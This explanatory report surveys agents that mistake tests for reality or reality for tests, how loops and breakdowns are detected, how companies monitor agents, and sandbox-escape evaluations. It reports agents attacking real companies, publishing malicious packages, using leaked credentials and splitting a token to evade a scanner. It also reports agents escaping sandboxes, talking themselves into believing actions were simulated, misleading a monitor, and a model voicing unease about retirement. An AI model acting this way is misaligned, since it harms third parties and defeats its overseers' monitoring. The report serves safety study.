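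Jhaveri and colleagues discuss a sceptical 2026 position paper by Xiao and others, *AI Welfare Is Bullshit*. It mainly argues that the same training produces both the model and the signs by which people judge its welfare, so a developer can create or remove those signs through ordinary decisions. If a model fails at a useful task, the failure eventually shows in the world, but nothing outside the measurements would reveal a mistake about its welfare. Jhaveri and colleagues partly answer this by defining "functional welfare" in terms of how well it predicts behaviour, which makes it testable, but they leave moral status open.

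The sceptics' argument is especially strong against self-reports. A person who says they are in pain usually shows it in other ways, and nobody has trained them to say it. Training can change what a model says about itself, and Gemma largely stopped expressing frustration after 280 training pairs. Internal readings suggested that the training had also reduced whatever lay behind the words, but with another method or a more capable model, training might remove only the words. Different measures can also disagree within one conversation. In Jhaveri and colleagues' tests, Gemma's replies stopped sounding frustrated after a neutral question about a refrigerator, but its scores on a standard questionnaire about negative feelings stayed elevated.

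Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, before and after post-training, how it felt about the possibility that Anthropic would retire it. The base model answered that it had no personal desires or fears about its own existence. The post-trained model wrote that if it had something like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". Training reversed the model's answer, but neither answer is good evidence about whether the model experiences anything.

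## What happens when an agent cannot tell a test from the real world?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistook a simulated vending business for a real one and reported its $2 fee to the FBI, in an email that no investigator received. Agents also make the opposite mistake. In 2026, several took real computers for part of an exercise during security tests that turned out to have a live internet connection.

### Why one error costs more

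| | The setting is simulated | The setting is real |
|---|---|---|
| Agent treats it as simulated | Correct, but the test may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere | Possible harm to real people and systems |
| Agent treats it as real | Needless caution or alarm | Correct |

An agent that takes a simulation for reality may refuse a harmless action or plead with people who don't exist. An agent that takes reality for a simulation may attack a company because it thinks the company is a prop. Let *p* be the probability that the target is real, *H* the harm of attacking it if it is, and *B* the value of solving the exercise if it isn't. Going ahead makes sense only if

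(1 − *p*)*B* > *pH*, or equivalently *p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*)

If the harm would be 100 times as large as the benefit, the agent should stop once it thinks there is more than about a 1 percent chance that the target is real, even if it is fairly sure that it is in a test.

Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the 2026 incidents, would have failed this standard by its own estimate. Anthropic replayed its run up to an early point and asked how likely the target was to be real. The model answered 5 percent. When the investigators asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent at most and added that its next step was only to register an account.

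### Security tests with an open connection

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, all in tests built by Irregular, an outside security-testing company. In each, Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open, so it reached the internet without having to break out of its sandbox.

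The models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** couldn't solve the exercise and came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the website was real but attacked it in all four runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It had noted that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, then talked itself back into believing that everything was simulated. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database.
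- **An unreleased research model** spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It broke into a stranger's system, later recognised the name of a real company, and stopped.

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it. It tried to quit seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise. It never described its environment as simulated, so an agent can mistake a real system for a legitimate target without believing it is in a simulation.

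In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the newest of its three models was the one that stopped, but later replays gave less reason for encouragement. When investigators restarted the research model from the point where it had recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays. It might have stopped later in the others, but the original run was probably lucky.

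OpenAI (2026) reported a similar case from Irregular's tests. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, the network was again open by mistake, and the model broke into the real website. It also found and used credentials for the site. Irregular has found no effect beyond the site's own data. OpenAI says the model mistook the website for part of the simulation, but its account includes none of the model's reasoning. There is some reason to doubt this explanation, because Opus 4.7 was in nearly the same position and knew that its target was real.

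The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the problem lies in how companies arrange their tests, not in four separate model failures. A properly sealed network would have prevented all of Anthropic's incidents, but an open connection doesn't explain why one model stopped when it recognised a real company while another carried on.

In another case, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, deliberately gave agents internet access in a test so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst sequence, it invented several people to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The institute says it can't yet tell when the agent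 understood that its actions were real, so this run may not be a case of mistaken belief.

### Did Mythos 5 believe it was in a simulation?

In its July report, Anthropic took the models' stated beliefs largely at face value and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew that reading in September and now blames recklessness and what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

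The investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from its run, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised signs of a real system in only 1 percent of cases. It described the result as simulated in 72 percent and did not address whether it was real in the rest.

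This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. The copies had to answer a question the model was never asked during its run, and they hadn't read the instruction that there was no internet access. An agent that has read that instruction has good reason to be suspicious of a website that seems real.

But the instruction stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain why the model's answers changed. The investigators replayed the run to many different points and asked the model at each one whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, the model said they might in about 88 percent of its answers. By its 250th action, the figure had dropped to about 15 percent, even though the model had seen more evidence of the real internet. The figure fell almost to zero after the first compaction of the model's context and jumped to about 40 percent after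 the second. Two compactions in one run are weak evidence, but they suggest that a summary can strengthen or weaken a model's belief that it might be affecting real systems.

Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation, but its actions depended only partly on that claim. In one set of replays, the investigators added signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replies mentioning that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model still acted outside its sandbox about 45 percent of the time. A line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, but it still looked for a simulated place to publish in 22 percent of replays.

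Permission was the important factor for Opus 4.7. Adding a record of the company's long history to the transcript barely changed how often the model engaged with the real website, from 69 to 67 percent. A notice forbidding access cut this to 23 percent, most of it harmless reading, and a firmer message from the operator cut it to zero. When first asked, the model claimed to have authorisation 75 percent of the time, but when asked who had authorised it, it admitted every time that it had no authorisation.

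Mythos 5 also interpreted events in a way that left it no way to discover its mistake. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it assumed they were scripted actors in the exercise. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reasoned the same way about its network blockade.

The model's account even misled one of Anthropic's AI monitors. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when it read the run with the model's reasoning included, and about half when the reasoning was removed.

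Anthropic found no single cause in the model's training. Many training environments are simulations, which may lead models to assume they are in one when unsure. In about 0.025 percent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that nothing was real. It was correct about the setting in those episodes, and the behaviour became less common as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded it consistently. But a model that behaves this way in simulations could do the same in the real world if it mistook it for a simulation.

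### Gemini 3 Pro and the year 2025

Mythos 5 argued, among other things, that someone must have staged the systems it reached because they gave the year as 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reasoned similarly about 2025, including in ordinary conversations where nobody was testing it.

People start using a model months after its training data ends and may continue for years, so the current date is always later than the data covers. Gemini 3's data ran only through 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model in November 2025, its replies rejected the year he gave and accused him of trickery. Storyboard18 reports that he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once he did, the model checked the headlines, and its replies accepted the date and apologised.

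In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer describes asking Gemini 3 to edit a nonfiction article about recent events in AI. In its displayed reasoning, the model treated the article as fiction, partly because the stated date was 18 November 2025 and partly because it was convinced that GPT-5 didn't exist. The writer found that it often concluded it was being evaluated when it wasn't. The writer could see only a summary of the model's reasoning, but Karpathy encountered the same disbelief in its replies.

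The belief also appeared in Gemini 3 Pro, a long-running agent in the AI Village. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that it thought it was in a "simulated 2025" and suspected that it might be in a test. They suggest that its distrust of dates later than its training data made this worse. It was wrong about the year, but its suspicion of a test was more reasonable, since the Village is an experiment with assigned goals and an audience.

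Most of the known consequences are minor. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complains that a Gemini coding agent invented links to support claims about a war, then said that 2026 hadn't happened yet. The same mistake would matter more if the agent had access to other people's computers, because the agent could dismiss any recent certificate, news report or log entry as fake.

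A model that is often suspicious is not necessarily good at working out where it is. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges in situational awareness, the ability to work out and use details of its own deployment. These challenges test practical skills, such as noticing a limit in the agent's own settings, so they measure its judgement about dates only indirectly.

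### When the suspicion is correct

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is in a test "evaluation awareness." An agent that reaches this conclusion from good evidence has a true belief and isn't deluded, even if its wording sounds paranoid.

For AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, staff put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and asked it to learn what it could about how and why they had deployed it. At first, they blocked all outside network access except the connection to its language model. The agent identified AISI, inferred an employee's full name and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Staff tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to recover the same information. It also correctly concluded that it was being evaluated in a sandbox.

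The experiment shows that an agent in a sandbox may know more about its situation than the people running it expect. It doesn't show that agents routinely investigate their surroundings, since the institute had asked this one to do so. Removing the clues may not hide the test, because an unusually empty computer is also a sign of one.

Evaluators worry that an agent may hide bad behaviour when it recognises a test, or sandbag, which means deliberately doing poorly to seem less capable. But recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. Researchers at Google DeepMind examined Gemini's full reasoning in three sets of artificial scenarios and sorted it by what the model thought the scenario was for. Gemini behaved unethically less often than usual when it suspected a safety test or a trap, but more often when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing along with a simulation.

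In one scenario, Gemini had to guess a secret number from unreliable hints, and could cheat by opening the file that contained the answer. The instructions prohibited cheating, and in one version they allowed it to give up. It still often looked at the answer or got around the puzzle another way.

The DeepMind results are correlations, so the belief may not have caused the behaviour. A model already inclined to cheat might also be more likely to call its situation a puzzle. Still, the results fit the 2026 incidents, in which the agents thought they were in a hacking exercise rather than a test of their conduct.

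### Simulations taken for reality

There is less evidence about agents that mistake a simulation for the real world, perhaps because the mistake rarely hurts anyone. Claude's report to the FBI is one case, judging by what it wrote and did. The mistake can still cause trouble when a simulation isn't properly isolated from the real world. If Andon Labs had connected the email tool to the internet, real officials might have received the report.

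Anthropic's later attempt to recreate the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation is a partial case. The model did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, such as planting malicious code or breaking into a third party's system. In 24 percent of those harmful runs, it said the people it met were bots or actors but wrongly said the infrastructure was real. In the other 76 percent, it correctly treated the whole environment as simulated.

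Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did severe harm in 31 and 33 percent of runs. They concluded that they were in a simulation less often than Mythos 5 did, and they did severe harm only in runs where they had said they were in one. The absolute rates probably overstate how often the models would do severe harm in ordinary use, because another AI was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

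Evaluators often try to make agents mistake a test for the real world, since a test of conduct is most informative when the agent thinks the consequences are real. But this is hard to do. In Anthropic's recreation, language models wrote the messages that supposedly came from humans, and an agent that noticed this would have had good reason to think no humans were there.

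## How can a loop or breakdown be detected while it is happening?

The harness receives every tool request and result, so it can check for repetition without calling a model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three simple checks: a cap on the number of steps, a count of identical calls, and a test of whether the agent's state has changed in the last *k* steps. To count identical calls, the harness turns each call's tool name and arguments into a hash, a short code that is always the same for the same input. It breaks the loop when one hash has appeared *k* times.

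The guide's formal version is much stricter and counts any two identical calls within a window of *W* steps as a loop. It could flag the healthy auth.ts run, because the agent ran the same command before and after its edit.

*TIDE* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing states of the environment instead of calls. An agent completes a cycle when it returns to exactly the same state as before, and it is in a loop only if it immediately repeats that cycle. Editing auth.ts changes the state, so the second test doesn't complete a cycle. This definition is better, but it requires a harness that can read the state, which is easy for a folder of files and often impossible for a website.

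For coding agents, changes in files and test results are a workable substitute. When Gemini 3.1 Pro reread files for 250 steps on the matplotlib bug, a rule that stopped any run after 50 steps without an edit would have ended it 200 steps earlier. But the rule would also stop an agent that had good reason to read 60 files before making an edit.

### The rules in real harnesses

OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, has a stuck detector that is on by default. It examines everything since the last user message and flags the run in any of five cases:

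- The same action gives the same result four times.
- The same action gives an error three times.
- The agent sends three messages in a row without user input or meaningful progress.
- Two pairs of action and result alternate for six cycles.
- The harness keeps getting errors about the context window.

The detector ignores differences in timestamps and ID numbers, but it compares both the action and the thought that accompanies it. The first rule may therefore miss an agent that repeats a command with a new explanation each time. The detector also starts from the last user message, so if a harness for unattended work sends its "continue" prompts as user messages, each prompt restarts the count and a loop could be missed.

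OpenRouter, a service that connects software to models from many companies, offers a detector that counts repeated tool calls. A new user message cancels the detector's order to stop but doesn't reset its counts. The detector also recognises a repeated call when the model has only rearranged its fields. According to its documentation, it doesn't catch loops with changing inputs. For example, an agent that keeps clicking a few pixels to either side of a button could go on for hours without making the same call twice.

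According to koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, an open-source file modelled on Gemini CLI, that harness looks for consecutive identical calls. When it finds them, it adds a message telling the model to take a step back, and it stops the run only if it detects a loop again. The file also says, without citing a source, that Claude Code and Codex have no loop detection.

A loop-detection service in a code file from Google (2025) also looks for repeated sentences and has a setting for how often a language model should check the run. Gemini's 86 repetitions of "I am a disgrace" were text, so a detector that looked only at tool calls would have missed them. The service tracks whether the text is inside a code block, presumably because ordinary code repeats itself.

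OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* describes a general loop detector that is off by default and a narrower guard that is on. After the harness compacts the context and retries, the guard aborts the run if the agent keeps making the same call with the same arguments and getting the same result. Checking at this point makes sense because a summary can omit what the agent has already tried.

Any of these rules can stop a healthy run. In *How to disable loop detection?*, a user complains that Cursor reported "unrecoverable" looping while an agent was playing a game from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. A game can easily require the same move many times. PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, advises developers to loosen or disable its no-progress detector for an agent that has to keep checking a status page.

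Retries cause false alarms too. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, temporary faults cleared on half of all retries. At that rate, an agent that kept retrying would get three errors in a row (the first error and two failed retries) in a quarter of cases, and the OpenHands rule would flag it. Waiting for five errors would reduce this to one case in sixteen, but every real loop would run for two more calls.

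### The Meltdown Onset Point

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) propose a statistical detector for what they call a meltdown. They count contradicting earlier observations and inventing tool results as signs of one, along with looping. The detector calculates the entropy of the agent's last five tool calls:

*H*(*t*) = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the share of the five calls that went to each tool. The Meltdown Onset Point is the first step at which *H* is above a threshold and exceeds its value five calls earlier by more than a set amount.

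If an agent alternates between two tools, A-B-A-B-A, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and with natural logarithms the entropy is

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.67

The published threshold is 1.711 bits, which is about 1.19 in the same units.

| Last five calls | Entropy | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| A-A-A-A-A | 0 | No |
| A-B-A-B-A | 0.67 | No |
| A-B-A-B-C | 1.05 | No |
| A-B-C-D-A | 1.33 | Yes |
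| A-B-C-D-E | 1.61 | Yes |

The detector can therefore flag a run only if the agent has used at least four different tools in five calls, so it misses loops that use three or fewer. An agent that searches the web, fetches a page, reads a file, writes a new one and runs it gets the highest possible score, though this may be a good way to work.

Khanal and colleagues argue that requiring a sharp rise separates a meltdown from legitimate exploration, but they set the minimum rise at 0.000, so any increase is enough. Their harness also aborted a run when the agent called the same tool with the same arguments three times within six steps. This rule catches tight loops, but they present it as a way to control costs and don't use it to calculate the meltdown rates they report.

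They also suggest that some flagged agents were calling the same tool repeatedly with slightly different arguments. Their formula counts only tool names, so these calls would lower the entropy. If it also counted arguments, reading five different files would score 1.61 and reading one file five times would score 0, so a low score would be the warning sign.

Khanal and colleagues describe a plan to have people label 50 runs and choose the thresholds that best matched the labels, but they actually set the thresholds automatically from 1,590 short runs. They leave measuring the detector's precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of meltdowns it flags) to future work. Without those figures, a flag can't be taken as evidence of a breakdown.

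### Do stronger models break down more?

The study covers ten open models and 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Each task would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours. Each model tried every task three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 completed runs, or episodes.

On the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 had the highest meltdown rate, at 19 percent, followed by MiniMax M2.5 at 13 percent. These two models also completed the largest share of the work on those tasks, while most of the weaker models had no meltdowns. Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that strong models try ambitious, complicated strategies that sometimes get out of control.

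The metric could produce the same pattern without any breakdowns. A model that uses only three tools can never be flagged, even if it breaks down, while one that searches, reads, writes and tests will often exceed the threshold. Longer runs also give more chances for a false flag. If each step had an independent 1 percent chance of a false flag, the detector would flag about 10 percent of healthy runs within 10 steps and 33 percent within 40.

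Judging by the study's figures, many flags were probably harmless. On tasks that would take a person 5 to 30 minutes, the detector flagged 10 percent of DeepSeek V3's runs, but the model failed only about 7 percent of all its runs. Even if every failed run was flagged, roughly three in ten of the flagged runs must have succeeded. In those runs, either the model recovered or nothing had gone wrong.

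Ability doesn't fully explain the differences between models either. Kimi K2.5 solved the same share of the longest tasks as DeepSeek V3, 79.8 percent, but its meltdown rate was only 4 percent. The two may choose tools differently. Someone could check this by reading a sample of flagged and unflagged runs without knowing which were flagged.

An agent that kept a record of what it had tried might notice a loop by itself. The study offers some evidence on whether notes help, because its second harness let the agent save notes and included them in every later request. On the two longer groups of tasks, no model did better with notes. Kimi K2.5's average score, a weighted share of subtasks completed, fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and Mistral Small 3.2's fell from 0.71 to 0.58. Several other models changed by 0.03 or less.

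Khanal and colleagues blame the extra steps and extra text. Their agents also received the conversation history at every step, so the notes mostly repeated what was already there. The result is a reasonable argument against adding notes to runs of up to 70 steps, but it is weak evidence about the ten-day run by Nijkamp and colleagues, where only the agent's files survived a context reset.

### Comparing a run with healthy ones

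A detector can also learn what healthy runs look like and flag departures from them. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built a small program that predicts an agent's next step from features such as the wording of its output, the tools it calls and how long they take. The program measures how far each actual step differs from the prediction and adds up the surprise:

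*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − κ)

Here *z*ₜ is the surprise at step *t*, on a scale based on healthy runs, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose κ is 0.5 and the alarm goes off when the total exceeds 2. One odd step with a surprise of 1.5 raises the total from 0 to 1, and a few normal steps bring it back to 0. A run of mildly odd steps, each with a surprise of 0.8, adds 0.3 per step and triggers the alarm on the seventh. The method can detect slow drift, but only after a delay.

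Dubey tested this monitor on 2,823 runs, many with faults deliberately added. It caught between 48 and 100 percent of loops, depending on the set of runs, but at most 20 percent of cases where the agent had received the wrong document. An agent working steadily from a wrong document behaves much like one without a fault, and so would an agent with any false belief that hadn't yet caused visible trouble.

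The monitor also had to be recalibrated for each model. When calibrated on a Qwen model, it raised false alarms on 75 percent of a Llama model's healthy runs on matched tasks. It did much better when calibrated on the Llama model's own healthy runs, scoring a failed run above a healthy one about 88 percent of the time. On another research team's collection of runs, it caught 4.8 percent of failures at the setting meant to limit false alarms to 5 percent. Most of those runs ended within three steps of the first error, which left little time for the surprise to add up.

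Checking an agent's claims against the record worked better than statistical monitoring. Dubey wrote a program that uses the tool results an agent received to recalculate any total it states. The program caught 60 percent of failures and raised no false alarms on 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, the statistical monitor caught 54 percent of failures and flagged 17 percent of the healthy runs. Adding a check that the agent had made every required call raised the share of failures caught to 96 percent. These checks suit tasks with a known procedure and a numerical answer. A claim such as "the network is blocked" needs a separate test, like the web request that helped change Gemini 2.5 Pro's conclusion in the AI Village.

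### Having a model read the run

Another language model can read the transcript and look for problems that nobody has written a rule for. The detector in *Sentry* (2026) receives the task, the most recent part of the run and a description of the available actions. Its instructions are to judge only whether something is going wrong at the moment, not whether the task will succeed. It looks for actions that can't be carried out, for repetition, stalling, excessive exploration or badly timed stopping, and for assumptions that nothing in the run supports.

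The last category could include a false belief about the environment, which a loop counter can't detect. But a detector that reads only recent steps may not have the evidence against the belief. In Vending-Bench, a detector would have needed both the email with the delivery estimate and the later error.

Such a reader also makes mistakes. Dubey found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, in this role, caught 54.8 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 5.2 percent of healthy cases. It caught every case of an agent drifting from its goal but only 18 percent of cases in which the agent had received corrupted material.

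Because most sessions are healthy, a false-alarm rate of 5.2 percent can still produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a model with these rates checks 1,000 sessions, of which 50 contain a real failure, close to the share of sessions in which Meta's classifier flagged loops. It would catch about 27 of the failures and wrongly flag about 49 healthy sessions, so almost two alarms in three would be false. Checking each session repeatedly would catch more failures but also raise more false alarms.

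### What OpenAI says about its own monitors

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company began to monitor whole runs as well as single actions. A scanner had blocked one of its agents from using a login token. The agent split the token into two pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. Each step could look acceptable on its own. The agent stated its purpose in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, so a monitor that read them could have caught the workaround.

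OpenAI's new monitor could pause a session and alert the user, who could let the agent continue if the alarm was false. When the company replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged all the misses to be low in severity. In one of the misses, an agent was stuck because every command was hanging, so it tried to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the attempt timed out. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately conservative and has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but it gives no false-alarm rate.

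OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layered system the company had by October. Small classifiers called activation probes first look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. A language model then reviews the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent examines anything suspicious in more detail. For sensitive work, another automated step compares the transcript with network logs before the system alerts a person.

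According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the probes are set to catch as much as possible, even if that causes false alarms, which the later layers can dismiss. OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5 percent of the activity that the probes did not flag, in case they missed something. The reviewer looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test. An agent that keeps rereading one file does none of these things, so a harness still needs its loop counter to detect the loop.

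OpenAI reviews its most advanced training runs and its internal use of Codex only at the end of each turn and whenever the agent compacts its context, though it is moving towards checking at least every 30 minutes. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system took up to 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet during training in September. A person began to review the alert three minutes later.

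OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay is an easier test than an unfamiliar attack because OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in response to this incident. OpenAI also acknowledges that its misalignment monitors weren't running during the original test, which contributed to the delay in detection.

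A half-hour delay is short compared with the 30 hours those agents needed, but Gemini CLI could overwrite a user's files in a few commands. Waiting for a person to see an alert adds further delay. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that, outside its most advanced training, OpenAI's alerts reach people only during working hours, and that alerts for internal Codex traffic are switched off. Anthropic's system reads internal transcripts afterwards, so it may reveal a problem too late to interrupt it. Outside testers have found gaps in the monitoring at both companies.

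These monitors depend heavily on the agent's written reasoning, which the companies consider a fragile source. Claude Mythos 5 misled one of Anthropic's monitors. Running one monitor with access to the reasoning and another without it would make it harder for an agent to mislead both, but it would also produce more false alarms.

A correct alarm is useless if it leads to no action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that most contained the evidence needed to stop the failure. The error was detected in a third of the runs, but the response never removed it. The study included only failures, so it would have left out any run that a timely response had saved.

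## What ends a stuck run safely, or prevents it?

On 27 June 2026, a security monitor at OpenAI flagged agents scanning the company's internal network. According to OpenAI's later technical report, staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a package server to exchange messages and reach other machines. The staff on call advised that the run could continue. The agents kept control of the server for another week, until their traffic brought it down on 4 July. Staff took it offline, closed the routes they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the public internet through a different flaw.

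The alert was correct, but nobody stopped the run. When staff stepped in, they repaired the server and resumed the same kind of test. A remedy has to fit the cause. Closing a security hole doesn't help an agent whose task is impossible, and a way to give up doesn't help an agent that wrongly believes it is making progress.

### Limits on steps, time and money

A limit works whatever the cause because the harness can apply it without judging the agent's state. It would have ended Gemini 3.1 Pro's rereading of matplotlib files sooner, but no sensible limit would have stopped Gemini CLI from overwriting its user's files, which took only a few commands.

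A cap on the number of steps will end a stuck run, but choosing the number is hard, and there is little published evidence on how to do it. A team's own healthy runs are probably the best guide, since Dubey's monitor failed badly when moved from one model to another. Each job needs its own cap as well as the overall one, or one looping job can use up the whole night's budget. In their ten-day run, Nijkamp and colleagues capped the resources for every experiment and limited the whole campaign to 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, of which it used 2,215.

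Several short sessions send far less text than one long one, because the harness resends the history at every step. At 1,000 tokens per step, one session of 400 steps sends about 80 million tokens, while five sessions of 80 steps send 16 million. Including 2,000 tokens of notes in every request adds 0.8 million. Many providers charge less for text they have already processed, so the cost will fall by less than the token count.

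The agent should probably know the exact limits. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet hurried because it misremembered the rule that would end its run.

### A way to report that a task is blocked

An agent with an impossible task needs an acceptable way to stop. The message board used in the Hugging Face incident grew out of a request made on 12 May, when an agent in training couldn't reach a protein database it needed. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have the database, so it left a note on the package server asking for an upload. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began adding their own. A tool for reporting the missing database to a person would have given the first agent a better place to send its request, though it might have left the note anyway.

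A tool that lets an agent report a blocked or impossible task has to end the run. If the harness replies "continue", the agent is still stuck, as it was in Vending-Bench. The report should also include evidence, such as the failed command and its output, because an agent can be wrong about being blocked. "Blocked" and "impossible" need separate labels because a person can unblock a task by supplying a file or a permission, but an impossible task requires a change to the request.

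A model also needs an incentive to take the exit. OpenAI is expanding training that provides one by rewarding models for recognising broken tasks and stopping. That training depends on labelling impossible tasks correctly, and OpenAI has set some impossible tasks by accident.

ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions can cut the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Because they combine several changes, OpenAI's figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a safe exit. It also doesn't show whether the agents then stopped or failed in less noticeable ways.

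### Siren

Anthropic has tested some of the parts separately. Its Siren evaluation, published on 24 November 2026, gives Claude routine system-maintenance jobs in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) describes more than 1,700 scenarios built from 26 sandboxes, ranging from light separation to full virtual machines. Each sandbox has a configuration error or publicly known flaw that is easy to find, so the test mainly measures whether the agent chooses to leave, rather than whether it can.

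Something useful for the job, such as a password, a file or an imitation of a web service, is placed outside the sandbox. Some jobs can't be done without it. The agent may be told to search thoroughly or that the job is urgent, but no prompt permits it to leave. A second sandbox surrounds the first, so an agent that gets out can't harm anyone.

Four recent models (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) looked outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. Anthropic counts it as misuse when a model uses what it finds there in a way that no reasonable reading of the job allows. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* gives misuse rates of 0.6 to 1.6 percent for these four models, 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8 percent for Mythos 5. In a typical case, the agent reads a password outside the sandbox and runs a command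 with it, convinced that the job allows this. Anthropic's engineers have also seen Claude "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task.

If agents leave because they misjudge what they may do, clear rules should help. Anthropic tried three measures:

| Measure | Result | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the sandbox and six rules, including to stop and report missing access | Models went outside 68 to 96 percent less often | The separate effect of each rule is unknown |
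| A tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox | Trips outside fell by 7 to 33 percentage points | Recent models still left in up to 10 percent of scenarios, even with a second tool showing earlier reports |
| A filter that checks each command before it runs | It blocked the first command towards the lure in 96 to 100 percent of misuse episodes | Anthropic had tuned it on the same episodes, and it misses some file-reading tools |
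| All three together | Misuse fell to 0 percent in five models and 0.1 percent in Mythos 5 | Two models completed about nine points fewer of the feasible jobs |

The first measure, describing the sandbox and its rules in the instructions, takes the least effort and had the largest effect on the recent models. With it, they left the sandbox at a rate of about 2 percent or less, according to Anthropic's summary, which is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). Mythos 5 still left in nearly a quarter of scenarios. Since the rules cut every model's rate by at least 68 percent, Mythos 5 must have left in roughly three-quarters or more without them. Instructions alone are therefore a poor safeguard for a model with a strong tendency to leave.

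In a queue of 100 jobs where ten are impossible, a nine-point loss would leave about eight of the 90 feasible jobs unfinished. That is acceptable for most overnight work, because a person can retry a job in the morning, but it would be irritating in a queue where nearly every job is feasible.

Siren's rates don't estimate how often agents leave real sandboxes. The recent models raised the possibility of a test in 43 to 67 percent of scenarios, compared with 29 and 36 percent for the two older ones, so part of the improvement between versions may reflect suspicion of a test. Anthropic attributes some of the improvement to training that discourages crossing limits, but says this training can't fully explain the result for Mythos 5.2. Comparing the same model with and without the rules avoids much of the problem of suspicion, though the rules may make a scenario look more like a test. Siren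 also counts only boundary crossings, so an agent that stayed in the sandbox and looped until its budget ran out would count as well behaved.

### Testing before blaming the machine

A description of the sandbox may prevent some false beliefs too, since an agent that knows the network is off by design doesn't need another explanation when a download fails. But the description must be true. In Anthropic's security tests, a false statement that Claude had no internet access made real websites look like part of the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* now calls for a check of the sandbox's configuration before every cybersecurity evaluation. An ordinary harness can do the same by trying to fetch an outside page and write to a forbidden folder before the run starts, then copying the results into the agent's instructions.

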